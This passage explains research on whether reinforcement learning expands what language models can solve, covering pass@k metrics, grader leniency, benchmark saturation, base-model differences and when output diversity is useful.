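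Differences in answer format can also make a model appear to have gained new abilities. In Yang's study, the 32-billion-parameter model reliably solved nine physics problems on which its base model had failed all eight attempts. On six of them, the base model's answer differed from the correct one only in form. With a more lenient grader, the model's reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4.

Easy benchmarks make it hard to detect whether training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Qwen2.5-7B already solves 96.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, which leaves only 19 problems that training could add. AIME has more room for improvement but only 30 questions.

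Results from one base model may not apply to another. Duan examined 18 training runs on two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Independent runs from the same base model largely improved on the same rarely solved problems, even though they used different algorithms and data. The correlation between the two base models in which of these problems improved was only 0.25. Nearly all the models in this dispute have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach much larger ones.

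### When one method is what the user wants

A narrow policy is often better for a user who needs one answer. In that case, keeping a less reliable method helps only if it works better on some problems and the policy can identify them.

Variety is more useful when a program or a person can choose among several answers. A coding system, for example, can generate 20 programs and keep one that passes the tests, so pass@20 on realistic tasks is a better guide than pass@1. Pass@1024 matters little if the system never makes more than 20 attempts. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that supervised fine-tuning may suit tasks that need varied output, such as writing stories or searching for prompts that make another model misbehave.

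When a model will face new kinds of problem, a team can hold a few task families out of training and compare an early checkpoint with the final one on them. If pass@1 on those families is still rising, the loss of diversity has not yet outweighed what the model is learning. Early stopping makes sense here too if pass@1 has levelled off while pass@k falls.
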